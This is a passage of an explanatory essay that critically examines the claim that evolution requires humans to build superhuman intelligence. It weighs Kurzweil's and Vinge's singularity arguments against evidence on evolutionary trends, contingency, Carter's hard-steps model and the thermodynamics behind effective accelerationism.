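# The technological singularity as an evolutionary imperative: the claim and its critics

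## What the claim says and what it assumes

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that people can no longer use past experience to predict what will happen. Most writers treat it as an event in the history of computing, but some futurists also place it in the history of life. They argue that evolution produced humans, humans produced technology, and technology will soon produce minds greater than ours, so anyone who builds such minds is continuing the process that produced us.

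The best-known version comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity*, an interview that the website Edge published in March 2001, he said that ever-faster progress, with intelligence growing exponentially, is "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution". He rejected the idea that we should stop because human beings are fine as they are, calling it a "misplaced fond remembrance" of what human beings used to be.

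In this passage, Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will keep growing, tells his listeners what human civilisation is about, and reproaches anyone who would rather not take part. We can call the whole claim, that evolution requires us to surpass human intelligence, the evolutionary directive. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "requires" means, and before that on what "singularity" means, a word its proponents use in at least three ways.

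### Explosion, horizon and merger

The oldest sense is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than we can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good), but nobody did. His argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain would approach a fixed limit (1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2). An intelligence explosion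 in the full sense needs improvements that come faster or get larger.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word a second sense, a horizon past which prediction fails. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* gives as the earliest use, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He thought this horizon already troubled novelists, who had to include a nuclear war to slow progress down if they wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as the point where our models must be discarded, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s,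 but he took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge himself thought the future would become unknowable because someone smarter than us would be doing the inventing.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, and as the culmination of a merger between our biological thinking and our technology. He borrows the word from mathematics, where the function y = 1/x has a singularity at zero because y grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Exponential growth has no such point, since a quantity that doubles every year is still finite after any number of years. Kurzweil accepts that growth rates stay finite, and says the rupture exists only from the standpoint of people who have not enhanced themselves. He can therefore describe life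 after the Singularity, which he expected shortly before the middle of this century, while Vinge says that nobody can.

Each of these could happen without the others. Machines might redesign themselves without any human joining them, or people might merge with their devices over centuries without any runaway self-improvement. The difference between merger and succession, in which machines take over from humans as the most capable agents, matters most for the evolutionary claim. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil quotes, called the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs". If surpassing human intelligence means succession, then appealing to our destiny amounts to asking humans to make way for machines.

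Three other terms need defining. Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a human-level mind running very fast, from a strong form that differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. When doctors use an antibiotic, the bacteria that happen to resist it leave more descendants and resistance spreads, though nothing in the process aims at resistance. Teleology explains a process by a goal it supposedly aims at, as when we say a carpenter saws a plank in order to make a shelf. "Destiny" is a teleological word, and Kurzweil applies it to a process that natural selection explains without any goal.

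### Forecast, purpose and duty

Suppose someone says that a farmer's daughter is to take over the farm. This could be a forecast (she will), a purpose (her parents raised her for it) or a duty (she ought to). Any one of these can be true without the other two. She may take over because she finds no other work, although nobody raised her for it and she would have wronged no one by leaving. Her parents may have raised her for it, yet she moves to the city and does nothing wrong. Or she may have a duty to stay because she promised her parents she would, although they raised her to be a doctor and she is going to leave.

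The claim that the singularity is an evolutionary imperative can be read as a forecast that intelligence greater than ours will come, as a statement that our purpose is to create it, or as a claim that we have a duty to create it. Evidence for one reading is not by itself evidence for another, so someone who moves between them can seem to have proved more than they have.

One problem with the purpose reading is that natural selection, unlike parents, has no intentions. It makes literal sense to ask what parents raised their daughter for, though even their purpose does not bind her. Someone who says that evolution made us in order to build greater minds has to add something else that could give evolution a purpose, and some philosophers have been willing to. An essay in the journal *Cosmos and History*, also titled *The Singularity*, connects Kurzweil with a long Western tradition in which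 humans can become virtually divine, and with Hegel in particular, who saw humankind as the instrument through which absolute spirit comes to know itself. Kurzweil himself told the Academy of Achievement that he sees evolution as a spiritual process and technology as its cutting edge.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument for the directive runs through five premises.

1. Direction. Evolution tends toward greater complexity and, in the end, greater intelligence.
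2. Continuity. Technology carries on the same process by other means.
3. Acceleration. The process speeds up according to a law, so that we can project it past the human level.
4. Inevitability. No person, company or government can stop it.
5. Authority. Where evolution is heading is where we ought to go.

Kurzweil asserts all five, though not in one place. For Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that evolution's general trend is toward greater order, which usually brings greater complexity. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he called technology an evolutionary process that runs on "survival of the fittest, just like biological evolution". The acceleration premise is his law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. On inevitability, he told Edge in 2001 that ethical debates are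 like stones in a stream, with the water running around them. In *One Half an Argument*, also on Edge, he wrote that he views the progression of evolution "as a good thing, indeed as a spiritual direction".

Kurzweil hedges this claim. He says in the same piece that no particular story of the twenty-first century is inevitable, and *The Six Epochs* allows that the Singularity will amplify our destructive inclinations too. He seems to think that the acceleration is fixed but that what people do with it is still open.

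His reasons for inevitability are mostly economic rather than evolutionary. He told Edge that a computer company would go out of business if it stopped making more powerful machines, and that thousands of small, sensible product improvements will lead to machines of human-level intelligence. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* quotes him in 1999 as saying that stopping would mean "repealing basic realities of economic competition". When he speaks of a moral imperative, he means helping the billions of people who suffer from disease and poverty. One could accept all of these arguments and still think that evolution has no direction.

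The readings draw on different premises. The bare forecast needs only inevitability and the often unstated condition that superintelligence is possible. Adding acceleration gives the forecast a date. The forecast needs direction and continuity only if evolution is the reason for expecting the event. The purpose reading always needs those two, plus the further premise that a direction is a goal, which doesn't hold in general, since rivers run downhill without having the sea as their purpose. It can do without acceleration and inevitability, since a purpose may go unfulfilled. The duty reading, when it rests on evolution, needs direction, continuity and authority. Inevitability fits poorly with it, because nobody has to be urged to bring about what will happen anyway. A defender can answer that we might still have a duty to hasten the event, or to stop wasting effort on resistance, but that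 is a weaker duty than the word "destiny" suggests.

Good and Vinge claim much less than Kurzweil does. Good's paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. If that is a call to build one, the duty rests on survival, not evolution. He does remark that "metaphysically we might consider that the function of evolution is the attainment of understanding", but only in passing, with an exclamation mark, in a discussion of how brains store meaning economically. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on this remark.

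Vinge uses evolution as an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, humans solve problems thousands of times faster by imagining outcomes, and machines that imagine faster still would be ahead of us by a comparable margin. He argues that nobody will stop them because people and states compete with each other. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, but he took seriously the possibility that it can't. The same essay considers that single neurons may compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never start. He told *Wired* in 1995, in a passage archived by Elon University, that his claim was "very narrow" and said only that if we ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow. He also did not claim that the process had any authority. He listed human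 extinction among the possible results and said he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. Refuting the premise that evolution has a direction would therefore damage Kurzweil's case but barely affect Vinge's.

### Certain, probable and doubtful

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini sort people by how sure they are that AI will transform society, leaving aside whether that would be good. They call those who think it will "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think it is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought a posthuman future depended on current technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. He considered both likely but neither guaranteed.

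Skeptics also divide into strong and weak, but whereas strong transformationalists are the most sure about the distant future, strong skeptics deny that anyone is entitled to be sure about it, in either direction. A weak skeptic is willing to forecast the long run and thinks the transformationalists have the wrong curve. The main example is Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting S-curves (growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off). A strong skeptic, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, thinks long-range technological forecasts are meaningless or not worth prioritising. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

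This classification concerns the forecast reading only. A person can be a weak transformationalist and reject both the purpose and the duty, which is roughly where someone stands who thinks superintelligence likely and dreads it. Fisher and Severini also count Vinge as strong, because he argued that competition and accelerating progress suffice to make the outcome inevitable. That seems a little too firm for an author who wrote "maybe it won't happen at all" and who, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gave a talk in 2007 with the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

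Their main criticism is about the burden of argument. To believe that human-level machine intelligence is on the horizon, they write, one must hold that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that we could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology keeps progressing exponentially. The strong transformationalist must be certain of all of this. If there are three such claims, each 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. They are probably not independent, so the true figure could well be higher. The demand for exponential progress is also too strict if the question is whether superintelligence will ever arrive, because steady linear progress would get there later if nothing blocked it. Someone who claims only that it will arrive eventually therefore has less to prove than someone who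 gives a date.

### The rival view

The view opposed to the directive is that dates and trajectories are uncertain and partly a matter of choice. This view is modest in one respect, but it needs support like any other. To say that nobody can know when superintelligence will arrive is to make a claim about the evidence, for instance that past forecasts have done badly or that the data fit several different curves, and such claims can be wrong. Fisher and Severini point out that Modis, the critic of Kurzweil's exponentials, fitted an S-curve in 2005 and expected internet use to level off at around 72% of the population. Modis had called that figure notional. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%. Doubters also do not always accept that someone who cannot tell whether an event will come in five years or in eighty has no grounds for dismissing five.

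Uncertainty about the date does not refute inevitability either, just as people are certain to die though almost none of them know when. Uncertainty about the path may even support the claim. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain) and took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, because if one fails another may work. To refute inevitability, a critic has to show that all the routes could fail or that people could block them all.

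Only the rival view's claim about choice bears on inevitability. Vinge conceded some of it when he wrote that even the largest avalanche starts from small things, and that we have the freedom to set the initial conditions. Fisher and Severini go further and suggest that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling. Companies and states that think superintelligence is coming will race to be first, and if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The outcome would then be a product of human decisions rather than evolution, but that would not make it easy to avoid. Bank runs also happen because depositors believe in them, and a depositor who understands this still has a reason to withdraw money before the others do.

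## Whether biological evolution tends toward intelligence

According to the direction premise, it was no accident that life began as something simpler than a bacterium and came to include humans. Nobody disputes that the most intelligent animal alive today is more intelligent than anything that lived a billion years ago, but biologists disagree about whether anything pushed life in that direction. The evolutionary directive depends on there being such a push and on its continuing past the human level.

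### Orthogenesis and the Omega Point

The strongest version of the premise is orthogenesis, the theory that an inner drive makes lineages evolve in a definite direction. The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word in 1893. In the decades around 1900, most biologists accepted evolution, but many doubted that natural selection was its main cause, and orthogenesis was one of the respectable alternatives.

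The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was still defending orthogenesis half a century later in *The Phenomenon of Man*. The Church had not let him publish the book, and it came out only in 1955, the year he died. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay on the website Religion Online, he defined orthogenesis as a "prescribed orientation offsetting the effect of chance in the play of heredity". He wrote in the book that life would only have spread out without it, like an aeroplane that can taxi but never takes off, and that with it there is "an ascent of life that is invincible".

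Teilhard guessed that nine out of ten biologists would deny that evolution has a direction, because they see no scientific grounds for calling a mammal more advanced than a bee or a rose. In response, he supposed that matter has an inner side as well as an outer one, that in animals this inner side is consciousness, and that the brain gives a rough measure of it. Ranking animals by the development of their nervous systems then places mammals above reptiles, placental mammals above marsupials, and later carnivores above those of the Eocene, whose brains were still smooth. Even in insects, the nerve ganglia gather toward the head over time. Teilhard thought that chance could not produce such an order, so he concluded that evolution must be directed toward consciousness.

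Teilhard expected evolution to continue. He believed human thought had already formed a new layer around the planet, the noosphere, and that minds would keep converging until they met in the Omega Point. *The Cosmo-Mystic*, an essay on him, quotes his description of this point as the "ultimate centre of personality and consciousness" and explains that he identified it with Christ. His is the strongest form of the purpose reading, since he believed that God gives evolution its goal.

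One weakness of the argument is the choice of scale. Sorting birds by wingspan would also produce an orderly series, with the albatross at the top, and that series would be equally good evidence that bird evolution has been heading for albatrosses. Teilhard chose brains because he had already decided that consciousness was what mattered. But he also wrote that almost any branch of the evolutionary tree, if followed for long enough, leads to forms with more developed brains. This claim about frequency does not depend on his choice of scale, and fossil evidence can support or undermine it.

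The drive itself is harder to defend. Teilhard left room for chance and Darwinian selection, but he thought that something psychological made use of them. He held that the tiger's ancestors developed sharp teeth because their line inherited and developed the "soul of a carnivore", rather than acquiring hunting instincts because their teeth were sharp. Geneticists have found no way for a temperament to do this. On the modern account, mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and natural selection depends only on present conditions. A fish with slightly better eyes may leave more young in a clear river, but in a dark cave it gains nothing, and its descendants there may lose their eyes. Selection cannot preserve a variant because it will be useful a million years later. A large brain burns energy every day, so it spreads only where its benefits outweigh that energy use during the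 lives of the animals that carry it. Long trends are still possible, because the same pressure can last for a long time, but nothing inside the lineage keeps a trend going once the pressure stops.

The molecular biologist Jacques Monod, quoted in IIT Kanpur's notes on *The Phenomenon of Man*, complained of the "intellectual spinelessness" of Teilhard's philosophy. He thought such systems appeal to us because we want to think we are "necessary, inevitable, ordained from all eternity". He may well have been right about the motive, but it isn't evidence against the claim that we were inevitable.

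### Trends without a drive

Even if evolution has no inner drive, we have to explain why the most complex organisms became more complex. In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea distinguished two kinds of trend. In a driven trend, most lineages change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in all directions, but a limit on one side means they can spread only away from it. Complexity has such a limit, because no organism can have fewer than one cell, and the first organisms were probably about as simple as a living thing can be. The Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this idea central to his book *Full House* (1996), arguing that life began near the lower limit and has stayed mostly bacterial, with complex organisms a small minority.

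Random change from a minimum level of complexity can look like a drive toward greater complexity. Suppose 10,000 lineages start at the minimum. At each step, every lineage moves one unit up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum (the square root of 2 × 100/π), about half are within 6 units of it, and the most complex is about 39 units above it. Someone who watched only the most complex lineages would see complexity climb from 0 to 39 and might infer a force behind the climb, though there is none. The climb also slows with time, because distances from the minimum grow with the square root of the number of steps, so doubling them takes 400 steps rather than 200.

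If lineages instead have a real bias and step outward 60% of the time, their average distance from the wall after 1,000 steps is about 200 units, and even the closest of the 10,000 is some 80 units away. Without the bias, the average would be only about 25 units, and some 250 lineages would be at the wall. This difference gives biologists a first test. The average and maximum rise in both passive and driven trends, but the minimum stays put in a passive trend and usually rises in a driven one. *Evolutionary Trends*, a review in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, illustrates this test with its own simulations.

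For life as a whole the minimum has hardly moved, since bacteria are still here in enormous numbers. That suggests a passive trend but doesn't prove one, because a bias might act only on lineages that have already moved away from the minimum. *Evolutionary Trends* also points out that a trend can be passive across a whole group but driven within its branches, if some branches are biased upward and others downward.

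Comparing ancestors directly with their descendants is a stronger test. McShea did this for mammalian backbones, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae in one column differ from each other, and found nearly as many decreases as increases. Horses had long been the favourite example of a steady advance, from a small animal with several toes to a large one with a single toe. The palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden found that horses hardly changed in size for the first 35 million of their 55 million years, and that afterwards some lines grew, some stayed much the same and some shrank. If a dwarf line such as *Nannippus* had survived instead of the modern horse, probably nobody would cite horses as an example of growth.

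Some tests do find a bias toward larger or more complex bodies. John Alroy, who studied North American fossil mammals, reported in 1998 that new species were on average about 9% larger than older species of the same genus. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues reported in 2008 that crustaceans had evolved more complex bodies in several separate lineages. Part of the explanation for cases like this may be that when an animal starts with a row of identical legs, almost any change to one of them makes the set more varied, so complexity in this sense tends to rise whether or not it helps the animal.

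Driven trends therefore exist, but they seem to be local to particular groups and periods. They are also trends in size or in the number of different parts, and having more kinds of leg doesn't make a crustacean more intelligent. The direction premise needs a separate argument that intelligence increases with complexity. Teilhard did look at brains, and he admitted that they can stop growing, which would mean the ascent is not invincible. He thought insects had been stationary for whole geological ages because a hard outer skeleton keeps them small.

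### Replaying the tape of life

Evolution could have a predictable result even if nothing drives it toward one, provided there are only a few good ways to survive and lineages repeatedly evolve them. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould denied that evolution is predictable. He imagined replaying the tape of life from the distant past, and he expected a different world with nobody like us in it. His reason was contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* opens with a passage in which he wrote that the final result depends "upon everything that came before".

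The same paper explains how this could happen at the level of genes. Some mutations help only in the presence of others, so a population that started with a different mutation may never reach the same outcome. If every mutation had the same effect on survival regardless of earlier ones, a population's history would not affect which mutations helped it next. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a study of starving bacteria, distinguishes two meanings of "contingent". The word can mean that an event was unlikely, or that it depended on an earlier event and was quite likely once that had happened. Human intelligence was obviously contingent in the second sense, but whether it was contingent in the first is disputed.

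Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, takes the other side. He has spent much of his career collecting cases of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) lists some microbial cases. Bacteria and archaea (two groups of single-celled organisms that separated very early) each evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and each produced forms that live in near-boiling water or in saturated brine. The usual example among animals is the image-forming eye, which may have evolved some 40 times. Conway Morris thinks that something like human intelligence was bound to appear as well, at least on a planet as suitable as this one, a view reflected in the title of his book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

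Several animals offer some support for the idea that evolution tends toward intelligence. Crows and octopuses both use tools. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, observe that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm with very little intelligence, so the two lines must have evolved theirs separately. Chimpanzees and other apes are cleverer in more familiar ways, but they are weaker evidence because they share most of their evolutionary history with us and may have inherited the basis of their intelligence from a common ancestor. Mills and colleagues also cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other species. This suggests that selection can produce problem-solving brains fairly readily. However, none of these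 lineages has built anything like a technological civilisation.

Biologists can come closest to running Gould's experiment with bacteria, which breed fast and survive freezing. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. His laboratory grew them under identical conditions and froze samples every 500 generations. The broth contained a little glucose, which the bacteria lived on, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population could use the citrate, but by generation 31,500 one had evolved the ability to do so.

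Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski wanted to know why the bacteria had taken so long to evolve citrate use. It might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it easier to evolve in this one population. They thawed samples from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, early samples should have evolved citrate use as often as late ones. They reported in 2008 that they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability again several times. A change that had occurred by about generation 20,000, and did not itself allow citrate use, had made the later step much more likely.

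This is good evidence that history can matter in the way Gould described. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use citrate. But how unlikely this is depends on the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and two colleagues selected directly for the ability and got dozens of citrate users from ordinary *E. coli* within about 100 generations. The study of starving bacteria also found extreme parallelism alongside contingency, with separate populations acquiring many of the same mutations. Experiments like these don't show whether large brains tend to evolve repeatedly, as eyes have, or only rarely, as citrate use did in the 30-year experiment.

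### Hard steps and the view from inside

All of this evidence comes from a single planet on which intelligence did arise, which creates a selection effect. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved, and will find in that planet's past an unbroken series of steps leading to it. This would be true whether intelligence appeared on every planet with life or on only one in a billion. So the fact that our ancestors became intelligent tells us very little about how likely that was.

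Crows and octopuses are better evidence than humans that evolution tends toward intelligence, because we could be here asking the question even if they were stupid. They are still imperfect evidence, since a planet that happened to suit brains unusually well would be more likely to produce both them and us.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival is still evidence of how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. Mills and colleagues set out his reasoning in detail. Intelligent observers appeared on Earth after nearly 5 billion years, and the sun will last for about 10 billion in all. Carter compared these figures with the unknown average time intelligence would take to evolve if nothing cut the process short. If that time is usually much shorter than the sun's lifetime, we should have appeared when Earth was young. If the two are about equal, unrelated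 biological and stellar processes happen to take the same time, a coincidence Carter found hard to believe. He preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars last. In that case, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and on the rare planets where it does, it mostly appears late in the star's life.

On this view, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", which Carter defines in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". The mathematics is like that of a lock-picking contest in which contestants have one hour to open two locks in order, and each lock takes 100 hours on average. Only about one contestant in 20,000 will open both. On average, those winners will have opened the first lock after 20 minutes and the second after 40, because anyone who took much longer over the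 first ran out of time. An observer who met only the winners might think the locks were fairly easy.

The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. Among the planets that finish in time, the last step falls on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the available period, which is halfway for one step, two-thirds for two and five-sixths for five. Carter placed us about halfway through and so allowed one or two hard steps. Later models suggest that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the sun burns out. That puts us 70 to 80% of the way through, which favours a larger number, so Carter later raised his count to five or six.

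The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. If these are hard steps, they should be roughly evenly spaced in time, and they are. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. If Carter was right, evolution does not tend toward intelligence in any useful sense, since almost no planets with life ever produce it.

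Mills and colleagues think Carter gave up too soon on the possibility that intelligence evolves easily. He saw no reason why it would then have appeared so late, but geologists have one, because for most of Earth's history the air could not have supported humans. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. Earth has therefore been fit for humans for only the last 9% or so of its history. Open-air fires need even more oxygen, nearly 88% of today's level.

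They also question whether something that happened once must have been unlikely. The first lineage to make an innovation may occupy the available space and keep others out. Or the innovation may have happened several times, but all the other lineages that made it died out without a trace. The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily this could happen. Biologists used to think that complex cells had turned free-living bacteria into organs of photosynthesis only once, over a billion years ago, in the lineage that led to plants. *Paulinella* did it again around 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three species with the resulting organs. If these species had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would suspect that it had happened twice.

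Mills and colleagues propose that surveys of other planets could decide between their model and Carter's, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if there are. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, or that our species was inevitable. Their model would make intelligence much more probable than Carter thought, but it would not bring back the idea of an inner drive, since more oxygen only removes an obstacle. Oxygen also can't account for the last part of the delay, because animals had breathable air for some 400 million years before any species built cities.

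### Past the human level

The evidence supports only a modest claim that evolution has a direction. Maximum complexity has risen, as one would expect if lineages spread away from a lower limit. Some groups have real biases, though not always toward greater complexity, and selection has produced intelligent animals more than once. Whether it would usually produce something like us remains open, because Carter's model and its rival both fit the evolutionary timeline.

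The case that evolution tends toward intelligence beyond our own is weaker, since every example of convergence lies at or below our level. Crows and octopuses suggest only that evolution can reach their levels of intelligence by different routes. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved several times among our relatives and that our ancestors drove the other lineages to extinction. If so, our level of intelligence would be easier to reach than it looks, but that would not be evidence about higher levels.

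McShea discussed this point in 1994, using primates as his example. If a driven trend acts on most primates, including the clever ones, we can reasonably expect our descendants to be cleverer than us. If the trend is passive, a species at the far end of the distribution, like ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. In the random walk, the leading lineage, at 39 units, has an even chance of being at 38 after the next step. Given enough time, some lineage will probably pass 39, but it need not descend from the current leader. Even a driven trend can stop when a trait reaches its best size or when further growth does too much harm elsewhere in the body.

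A defender of the directive can look for a stronger push outside biology, for instance in thermodynamics, or can argue that technology continues what genetic evolution began. The defender needs one of these arguments in any case, because natural selection would need many generations to change the human brain very much, and Kurzweil expects the Singularity before the middle of this century.

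## Whether physics favours ever more intelligence

The founding argument of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that urges faster technological growth, is that thermodynamics might push steadily toward greater intelligence even if natural selection does not. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, someone using the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. Jezos set out the physics the same year in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points.

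### From heat to capitalism

Jezos starts from free energy, energy that can still do work, like that in petrol. An engine dissipates it, turning it into motion and then into waste heat. This raises entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can observe. Jezos cites the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and dissipate it. Jezos infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Two bacteria do this faster than one, so he treats replication, and evolution as a whole, as special cases of this principle.

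Jezos then treats intelligence as a faster form of adaptation, as Vinge did when he compared human problem-solving with natural selection. Companies and states adapt too, and markets move resources to those most useful to civilisation, so Jezos calls capitalism "a form of intelligence". He thinks regulators understand too little of this complicated system to steer it and tend to suppress the variety it needs. He concludes that we should follow the "will of the universe" by embracing its bias toward larger and smarter civilisations, and he has no particular allegiance to biological life.

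Some of e/acc's argument could be right even if its physics is wrong. For example, economists argued long before e/acc that central planners know too little to run an economy well. But the claim that the universe favours smarter civilisations depends on Jeremy England's results.

### What England's inequality says

A cup of coffee cools by giving heat to the room, and nobody sees it take the heat back and warm up again. Scientific American uses this example to explain irreversibility, which physicists can measure by comparing the probability of a process with the probability of its reverse. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this comparison to work out the least heat that something must release when it copies itself. His general inequality is

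β⟨Q⟩ + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] + ΔS_int ≥ 0

Here I and II are two conditions that an observer can tell apart, such as a dish with one bacterium and a dish with two. π(I→II) is the probability that a dish in the first condition will be in the second after a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability of going back in the same time. ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released into the surroundings during the change from I to II. β is one divided by the temperature, in units that make β⟨Q⟩ the entropy added to the surroundings. ΔS_int is the change in entropy inside the dish.

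The ordinary second law requires only that total entropy not fall on average. England's version requires it to rise by at least the natural logarithm of how many times likelier a change is than its reverse. The minimum is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, for a change a thousand times likelier than its reverse, and about 13.8 for one a million times likelier.

The inequality holds for any two conditions we define. In the preprint *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) observed that self-replication happens only "relative to an observer", because someone has to decide what counts as a copy. The formula has no term for life or intelligence, so we cannot use it to predict which structures will arise.

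England's lower bound on the entropy produced by a simple replicator does not determine how fast it will multiply. The bound is Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ), where Δs_tot is the total entropy produced per copy, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which a new copy falls back into its raw materials. Suppose one replicator makes 3 copies an hour and loses 1, while another makes 300 and loses 100. The second has a hundred times the net growth, but the minimum entropy produced per copy is ln 3 for both.

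England's own example is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that breaks down much sooner. He calculated that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggest that the reaction supplies about 10. DNA doubling at the same speed would have to release at least 16, which is more than the reaction can supply. RNA can copy itself this fast because it breaks down more easily. England concluded that one strategy for success is to be "simpler in construction and more prone to spontaneous degradation", which makes it difficult to use his work to argue that physics favours ever greater complexity.

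In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), the physicist Artemy Kolchinsky disputes even the bound on replicators. Whatever speeds up a reaction also speeds up its reverse, so if existing copies help raw materials turn into new copies, they must also help copies turn back into raw materials. The chance that any one copy reverts then rises with the size of the population, so δ cannot be a fixed rate.

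Real organisms usually break down into waste instead, and Kolchinsky argues that no universal law connects the rate of that process with the rate of copying. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. If δ is set to that figure, the minimum entropy a dividing bacterium must produce is 7.6 units. England estimates that it actually produces about 330 billion, so the bound is far too low to be informative.

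Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality and objects only to reading it as a law about growth and death. In *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's main relation by a different method. He thought the relation rested on serious physical ideas but said the biological discussion deserved further scrutiny.

### From a bound to a tendency

Each irreversible change must produce a minimum amount of entropy, but this does not imply that changes producing more entropy are more likely to happen. Similarly, anyone who climbs Everest must burn at least a certain number of calories, but it doesn't follow that people who burn more calories are more likely to climb Everest, since most of them are doing other exercise.

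England's 2013 paper offers Jezos better support, because it shows that if two replicators are equally durable and equally organised, the one that releases more heat has a higher maximum growth rate. But this is only the maximum that thermodynamics permits, and a replicator can release more heat without growing faster. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) raises a further problem for the idea that evolution is a special case of this physics. England's bound describes replicators that multiply freely in a closed container, and selection does not act on replicators growing this way.

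Dissipative adaptation comes from England's later work. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies the paper that Jezos cites as *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* and explains its main equation. The equation compares two possible outcomes for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it, as sunlight does on the Earth. An outcome is more likely if the system dissipates more energy on the way to it. It is also more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the route there is easy to reverse (because complicated routes are hard to travel in either direction), and if the amount dissipated varies little between routes. Jezos uses only the effect of dissipation, which favours an outcome when the other factors are equal, but they are very far from equal when the alternatives are a living thing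 and a heap of dead matter.

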